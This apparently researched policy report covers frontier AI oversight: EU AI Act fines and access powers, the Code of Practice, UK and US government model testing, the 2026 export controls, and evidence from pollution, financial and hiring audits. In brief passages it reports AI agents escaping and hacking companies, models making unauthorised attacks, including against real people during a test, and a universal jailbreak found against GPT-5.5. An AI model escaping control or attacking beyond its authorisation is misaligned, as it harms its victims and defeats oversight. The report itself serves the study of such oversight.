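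Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a required measure, or refusing access to a model. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* places all four under the same maximum, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover, for refusing information or access. With a lower ceiling, a company hiding a serious breach might find it cheaper to refuse access than to let the Commission in.

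Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. An Illinois court can impose at most $3 million for a single violation. But a European fine takes time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the documents behind them, and give it at least 21 days to answer.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The rules give this as one example of an interim measure. They don't mention stopping a developer from using a model internally, a step the FRONTIER Act would expressly allow.

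### How deep the access goes

Article 92 gives few details of what access to a model includes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets them out. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can match or exceed that of any of the developer's employees.

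The developer may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the testers' work. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would show what the testers are doing. This keeps the tests hidden from the developer, as Brundage and colleagues want for private audits.

In some respects this goes further than the employee-like access that Anthropic has given METR. For example, Anthropic does not let METR see its models' architecture, which source code would normally reveal.

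METR's staff at Anthropic still have an advantage over the AI Office because they can read internal documents and talk to employees without a particular suspicion in mind, whereas an Article 92 evaluation concerns a particular model. To learn why a manager overruled a safety team, the AI Office would have to request the relevant records, so it would first need some idea that they existed. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

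### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to do it. Its safety and security chapter is for the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. Before putting a new model on the European market, it must also prepare a model report explaining how it assessed the model's risks and what safeguards it chose. The report contains roughly the same information as a system card and a risk report combined. The Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

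Signatories must also bring in outsiders. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the rule, qualified independent evaluators must assess each model for systemic risk. The developer has to give them adequate access, which can include:

- the model's chain of thought
- its activations, the numbers it produces internally as it works
- its gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust it
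- the versions with the fewest safeguards

This is much firmer than what developers promise in their own frameworks, but it has two exceptions.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, this depends partly on whether the two models have comparable benchmark scores. The exception is sensible for a minor update, which could otherwise take scarce evaluators weeks to test, but it is risky when a change in training has effects that benchmarks don't measure. For example, a new model could score the same as its predecessor but have learned to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought.

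The other exception applies when a developer has made reasonable efforts and still can't find a qualified evaluator. This may happen often, since specialists are scarce. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offers terms that good evaluators refuse, such as a week's access and a veto over publication. The AI Office would have to decide whether such an effort was reasonable.

The Code lets developers choose their evaluators, but the Commission's powers make it harder for a developer to hide an unwelcome result. For example, if the AI Office needed the unpublished report on OpenAI's monitoring to judge the company's compliance, it could use Article 91 to demand the report, regardless of what the contract allowed the evaluators to publish.

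Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission, so it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but can't use the Code as evidence that they are meeting them. Christoph reports that these companies can expect more information requests and will have to explain their methods in more detail.

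### Who can read the documents

Most of what developers send to Brussels stays there:

| Material | What the AI Office can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | The full text from signatories; documents on request from others | Summaries from signatories, where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Training data | Details on request | A summary from every provider |
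| Replies to information requests | The full text | Only what the Commission chooses to disclose |
| Weights and source code | Access during an evaluation | Nothing, unless the developer releases them |

In their public summaries, signatories may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the law, to protect what they learn. The protected interests include trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Outside experts take on the same duty and must maintain their own security procedures. Companies normally send documents digitally, with a secure electronic signature. The implementing regulation also provides for live data feeds, and the Commission decides their method and duration. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-3 to include a permanent feed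 of this kind.

These protections give companies less reason to withhold information, though some may still claim that ordinary facts are trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that such claims would make the Act harder to enforce. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this concern. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted copy with a short description of each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company a week to object.

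If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can only complain in public, whereas the Commission can overrule the company. But the Commission does not have to publish its opinion of a model report. It might find a report's argument weak and persuade the developer to add a safeguard without customers ever knowing that anything had been wrong.

Confidentiality is less certain for people who volunteer information. An evaluator who gives the Commission a document during proceedings accepts that the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts may read it in full. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can refuse them access if the likely harm to the person who supplied the document outweighs the company's need to see it. Employees can use a separate whistleblower tool. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission promises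 confidential treatment to anyone who reports a violation through it. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through another channel.

### The first requests

Since 2025 the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it calls its first tool of choice (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Office has already received some information this way. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' attacks on other companies before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

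The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to issue them. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues, and the other concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the second set's recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

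According to the compliance firm Nemko Digital, the Commission used its safety requests to ask companies how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is especially useful because outsiders have had little evidence of what Anthropic and OpenAI did in response to METR's reviews. The Commission could now fine a company for a false answer.

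In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no fine, and there is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92.

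A case against either company would raise the question of whether the Act covers models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

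That reading would let the Commission act on the attacks, but only after they had caused damage. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would fit the Act's purpose better, since the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from development as well as use. The argument is harder to make for a model the company never intends to sell. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so a court may have to decide whether the Commission could demand access to it.

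### Does the Commission have enough experts?

Legal access is of limited use to officials who can't interpret what they see. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the AI Office "massively understaffed". It then had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and he wanted more than 200. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, though it had recruited specialists from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

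The Office has grown since then. Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more posts. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the new total is about 165 and that the recruits include lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become lead scientific adviser.

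These numbers are easy to misread because much of the Office does work other than supervision, such as promoting AI research and industry. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office now also oversees AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

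The Commission says it has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. It can also call on the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

This answer is reasonable for information requests. Checking whether 30 companies have published a training summary is mostly legal work. Safety questions take more expertise, but a small team can ask good ones, as METR did when its questions led Anthropic to correct its pilot report. Officials can ask the same sort of question even when a company would rather not answer.

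Evaluations are a bigger problem. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with help from the company's researchers. A company facing a fine may be much less helpful. A unit of about 40 people could probably manage a few such investigations a year, but not a thorough check of every major release. If the Commission withdrew a model, it would have to defend its tests in court against the people who built the model. It would also face considerable political pressure, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

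Outside experts could help, but Christoph points out that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The Commission must also take into account any contract an expert has had with the developer under examination, or with another developer, in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with OpenAI, and METR also works inside Anthropic. The Commission could still appoint either, but the developer could formally object that its examiner was not independent.

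## Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States

The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model but has few people who can test one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ experienced testers but cannot require developers to give them access. In June 2026 the US government began restricting models by other means, before it had decided what a model had to do to pass.

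### Agreements and access

AISI has no statutory power over developers, so it works through agreements. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In December 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the two sides intend, and neither could normally enforce it in court.

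CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI strategy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement doesn't mention how long CAISI has access to a model or who decides what it may publish.

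The UK and US AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Developers usually bring the institutes in late. OpenAI gave each institute a checkpoint representative of the launch version of GPT-5.5 and another that refused fewer requests (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the government tests, but SecureBio had the model from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the release. By that stage a company has paid for the training and planned the launch, so a tester has a better chance of changing the safeguards than of stopping the release. OpenAI doesn't say whether the institutes could read GPT-5.5's chain of thought, as they could in some earlier pilots.

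AISI does some work that isn't tied to a model release. Its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that frontier developers use inside their companies, much as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its cyberattack capabilities. AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI could compare the model with its predecessors because it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023.

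The first tests were short exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

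AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell how the model would do against a well-protected company. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with the equipment. However, the model's results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so they may understate what an attacker with more computing power could achieve.

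There is no sign that the test affected the release. Anthropic had decided on its own to restrict the model, and AISI doesn't claim to have influenced that decision. AISI doesn't say when it received the model, or whether Anthropic could approve or cut AISI's text.

The evaluation also provided an independent check on Anthropic's claims. Sam Altman had suggested in an interview that the company's warnings were "fear-based marketing", and few people outside Anthropic could test the model to find out. AISI, which had no product to sell, confirmed that the jump in ability was real. It also used the result in its advice to government. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI passes such findings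 to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on their defences.

### The release of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. AISI had found it about as strong as any model it had tested on short cyber tasks, and it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. When CAISI's specialists probed GPT-5.5 by hand, they saw only a marginal increase over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, although GPT-5.5 beat previous GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks. The two institutes measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other, but a minister who read only one of them might have been misled.

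Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was relying on safeguards to keep the dangerous abilities away from ordinary users. AISI also tested these safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a single way round them that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes and released the model, even though AISI had been unable to check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault.

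OpenAI had also hired outside specialists to attack the safeguards, and it reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. But it doesn't say that the launch version blocked AISI's.

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that government testing is of limited use if the testers can't confirm that a model is safe to release and the company doesn't have to listen to them anyway. He accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

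Hashim is right that the testing did not decide the release. OpenAI did not have to send AISI a working version and wait for the answer, though that might have taken only a few days. The testing still had an effect, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI broke them. A promise not to launch until the tester had rechecked any serious fault would have met much of Hashim's objection without giving the government a general veto.

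### The executive order of June 2026

Six weeks later the White House tried to establish this kind of testing more firmly. President Trump was due to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

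The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

- a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before anyone else outside the company received it, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next

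The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. It does not mention CAISI. NIST's director has a consulting role, but the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the most important decision.

Lawyers noted early on that the scheme might be less voluntary than it looked. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the procedures it created, including a review period that the government would manage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classified criteria would let officials widen or narrow the scope of their reviews without telling the public.

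### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government first restricted AI models on Friday 12 June, before the framework's 1 August deadline. The Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The ban covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company had no way to check its users' nationality. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic shut off all access to both models that night.

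The order was prompted by a weakness that Amazon researchers had found, according to Tom's Hardware. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written grounds for the order. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

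Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI reviewed the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had not previously asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and hoped to release the model generally within weeks.

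The accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only sent a list. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that the administration approved the customers case by case. OpenAI could in theory have refused, since this was a request, but Anthropic had lost its two best models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to expect similar treatment.

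### Had voluntary testing become licensing?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI strategy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had effectively created a licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. He wrote that even the officials running it did not seem to know what safeguards would satisfy them. He expected them to keep refusing licences until they had a standard, which might be classified and might also be bad, since few of them had worked on frontier AI. Ball's opening disclaimer that these are not OpenAI's views suggests some tie to the company, which had much to lose from the policy.

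He was too pessimistic in one respect, because Fable 5 came back within days even though the government had published no standard. The lack of criteria still mattered, because other developers couldn't learn much from the case. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its technical judgement can't have been the reason for the ban, and it is hard to see what Anthropic should have done differently.

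The security case for acting is still strong, and Ball accepts most of it. AISI had shown in April that a model could take over a weakly defended network by itself. Many hospitals, small banks and local utilities have networks like that and can't repair them in a week. Trusted partners that get a model first can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have it. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. And the GPT-5.5 release had shown that a developer might release a model before the best-qualified outside tester could check its safeguards.

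This justifies a delay, and perhaps a power to impose one, but not keeping the standard secret. Officials could withhold the test questions and still publish how well safeguards must hold up, how long a review lasts and who hears an appeal. After the episode, Anthropic agreed to work on standards for assessing this kind of security problem, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### Who attests that safeguards improved

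NIST writes that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. The two best-documented cases from 2026 each have a gap:

| Model | Who found the weakness | What the developer changed | Who vouches for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Several updates to its cyber safeguards | OpenAI; AISI could not check the final version |
| Fable 5 | Researchers at Amazon | A new filter for the technique they had used | Anthropic, which also reports CAISI's favourable view |

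GPT-5.5 is the clearer example of government testing leading to stronger safeguards, because a government tester found the fault and the developer acknowledges it. With Fable 5, the threat of losing the market, which came from the Commerce Department, probably did more than any test. Anthropic had a new filter in place and its models available again in under three weeks, faster than most responses to METR's recommendations, and CAISI only checked the result.

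### State testers and private evaluators

Government testers can use secrets that private evaluators never see. CAISI worked with other agencies to test whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and it could presumably draw on what those agencies know about real weapons programmes. The public learned only that CAISI had seen no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio tested the same model with its own questions, and OpenAI's summary of those tests is several paragraphs long and includes SecureBio's doubts about whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. SecureBio also planned to repeat its tests on the version OpenAI released.

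AISI and CAISI are in a stronger position than METR because they don't need a developer's fees, and a company that cut off either one would have to explain itself to a government. But the commerce secretary has also made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, a role that is awkward to combine with oversight.

Politics has hurt CAISI more than any developer has. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it and then reversed the decision. Transformer reports that he was still completing his onboarding at the time, while Ball writes that senior officials fired him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, got the job instead. Ball also relays reports that CAISI's staff spent much of the spring under a stop-work order and could not talk to other agencies.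 The order can't have covered everything for the whole period, since CAISI announced its new agreements in early May.

CAISI has kept working since then, reviewing Fable 5's safeguards in June and publishing a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July. But under the June order, CAISI is at most a technical adviser on which models are dangerous enough for special treatment.

AISI has been more stable, but it depends on decisions in Washington as well as London. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the American ban on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as covering foreign nationals in general, and the ban had no obvious exception for a friendly government's testers. On its face, it would have shut out AISI's British staff when an independent opinion would have been most useful.

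AISI is also much more open than CAISI. It published its own accounts of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic announced CAISI's verdicts on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in their own words. But METR now has one advantage over AISI when working at Anthropic, because it has an explicit right to tell readers what kind of material the company removed. AISI's report on Mythos Preview has no statement about removals, so readers don't know whether there were any.

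AISI has also disclosed its own failures. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under its control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI tightened the security of its test systems and published an incident report, followed in October by an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. AISI could not contain the agents in this case, which a tester must be able to do if it asks developers for their most dangerous models with the safeguards off.

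## What audits achieved in other industries

Outside oversight of frontier AI developers is too new for anyone to have measured whether it prevents harm. Older audit regimes provide better evidence, the strongest of which comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. American financial audits have a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. Audits of hiring software in New York City and of large online platforms in the European Union are closer to AI in subject but have produced less evidence about results.

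### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

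An audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000, roughly $480. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the system. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules:

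- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

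The other plants stayed under the old rules. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at some of these plants without telling the auditors beforehand, so the researchers could check how honestly auditors reported under those rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, with most readings just below it, but the colleges found that 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

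The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so bad auditors alone can't explain the old system's inaccuracy. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' re-checks.

#### Whether the plants polluted less

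About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and so was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, says that plants cut air and water pollution by 28%, which makes the result for air seem more certain than it was.

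The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction in pollution, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported its pollution honestly.

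Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and the benefit to society at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they had to borrow estimates of pollution damage. The reform would still have been worthwhile if the benefit had been only a quarter of their estimate.

The same team ran a second experiment in which the regulator doubled its own inspections of some plants and made the extra visits at random times. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that inspectors cited more than twice as many plants, but that plants only slightly improved their compliance. The regulator's usual inspections, which targeted the plants it suspected most, reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Random checks can keep auditors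 honest because no auditor knows which readings will be repeated, but officials were better at finding the worst polluters when they inspected the plants they suspected.

3ie (2019), which funds policy evaluations, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if, for example, the people re-checking the readings began to collude with the auditors.

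### Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, such as rules on who may approve a payment. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to give its opinion on those controls. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms.

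Many smaller companies are exempt from the outside opinion, including those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Researchers can compare exempt companies with those that must get the opinion, but the comparison is less reliable than the one in Gujarat because the exemption was not assigned at random.

#### What the outside opinion costs

The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies that lost the exemption. Their total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditors to prepare them for the change. GAO warns that these companies don't represent all public companies. Auditors also rarely bill separately for the opinion on controls, so the rise in total fees is only a rough guide to its cost.

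Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, those with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on this internal work, and larger ones spent about $1.8 million. That is less than 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The cost is a far greater burden for a small biotechnology company with no product to sell.

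The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told a House panel that the company had spent $11 million so far on the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement for an outside opinion, according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. He had an interest in a wider exemption, but Allen (2025), in testimony to Congress, also presented research evidence that the requirement may reduce investment in innovation at young companies, and that this harm may not depend on their size.

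Costs can also grow without any change in the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but the PCAOB said it had not changed its standard since 2007. Fees in GAO's sample were fairly flat from 2019 to 2023, so this company may not be typical.

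#### Whether it prevents false accounts

The usual measure of failure is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. According to Securities and Exchange Commission figures reproduced by GAO, in an average year from 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of exempt small companies made a material restatement, compared with 2.7% of companies the next size up, which needed the outside opinion. Those figures leave out "emerging growth companies", which are exempt for up to five years after going public and had a rate of 4%.

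The first comparison suggests that the outside opinion made little difference, and the second suggests that it might have helped, but neither is conclusive. Newly listed companies may make more mistakes because they are young, whoever audits them. Companies also restate their accounts only when someone finds an error, so a stricter auditor could increase the number of restatements while making the accounts more reliable. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by measuring the pollution themselves.

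Auditors' opinions on companies' financial controls are a poor early warning of inaccurate accounts. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given only 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. Cunningham (2025) testified to Congress that good controls don't guarantee accurate accounts.

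Companies also don't always fix the weaknesses they disclose. Of the management reports in 2025 that admitted ineffective controls, 76% came from companies that had reported ineffective controls before, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. The requirement probably makes companies more disciplined, as several audit committee members told GAO. But the evidence of its benefits, after more than twenty years of data, is less clear than the evidence from the two-year experiment in Gujarat.

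### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

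New York City specified what auditors of hiring tools should calculate, but the required measure can miss bias. For tools that give each candidate a score, auditors compare the share of each sex and ethnic group that scores above the median. Suppose half the men and half the women score above it, but men fill nearly all of the top 5%. An employer that interviews only the top 5% will meet hardly any women, while the published figures show no difference between the sexes. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, concluded for this reason that the measure can't reliably detect bias.

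The city left much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors could examine the same tool quite differently. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and also found problems with the data's reliability. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also gain from demand for better tools.

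Poor enforcement may have mattered more than poor measurement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

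The city had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that ignored the law altogether was therefore harder to catch than one that published a flawed audit, a problem Gujarat's regulator did not face because it knew where the factories were.

The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. His review dealt with enforcement, so it doesn't show whether hiring became fairer. The city still lacks good evidence on such questions, and New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

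### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

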